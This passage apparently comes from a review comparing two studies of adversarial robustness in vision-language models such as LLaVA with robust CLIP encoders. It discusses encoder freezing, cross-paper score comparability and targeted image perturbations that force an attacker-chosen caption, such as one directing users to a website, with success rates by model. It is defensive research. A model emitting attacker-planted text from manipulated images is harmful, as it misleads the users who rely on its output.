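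The two groups disagree about whether to freeze a robust encoder during this stage. Malik, Naseer and Khan recommend freezing it because they found that training it lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained theirs at one twentieth of the learning rate used for the rest of the model and still gained robustness. A low learning rate may prevent the damage, but they report no frozen version for comparison.

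Absolute scores from the two papers are not comparable. On COCO at 8/255, FARE scores 30.4 in one and 17.9 in the other, which used different images and a version of FARE retrained for larger inputs.

### Forcing a chosen answer

Some attackers want more than a wrong answer, such as a caption that tells the user to visit a particular website. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested six target sentences on ten images each, with 5,000 attack steps. At 4/255, the attack always succeeded against LLaVA with CLIP and never succeeded against the robust models. At 16/255, the differences were large:

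| Model | Successful attacks at 16/255 |
|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 100% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 65.0% |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 26.7% |
| Adversarial tuning at 4/255 | 20.0% |
| Adversarial tuning at 8/255 | 3.3% |

At this radius, the targeted attack succeeded more often against ΔLLaVA, which has the robust ΔCLIP encoder but no adversarial tuning, than against LLaVA with TeCoA. Adversarial instruction tuning therefore adds robustness to targeted attacks that the encoder alone does not provide.

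A model can also have a low attack success rate because it ignores the image. The targeted attack at 4/255 never made the robust models output the attacker's sentence. Under that attack, ΔLLaVA still described the images well, with a captioning score of 121.1, while LLaVA with TeCoA scored 65.2.

The result also depends on how many steps the attacker runs. At a radius of 8/255, LLaVA with FARE resisted most of the attacks by Wang, Xie and colleagues. Malik, Naseer and Khan used 10,000 steps and different targets, and most of their attacks on the same model succeeded at the same radius. The models with AdvXLCLIP-L still resisted these attacks.

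When Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked the most robust models with perturbations of size 16/255, some of the resulting images contained visible fragments of the target sentence. A person would notice such a perturbation, and a model may repeat the sentence because it reads text in images correctly.
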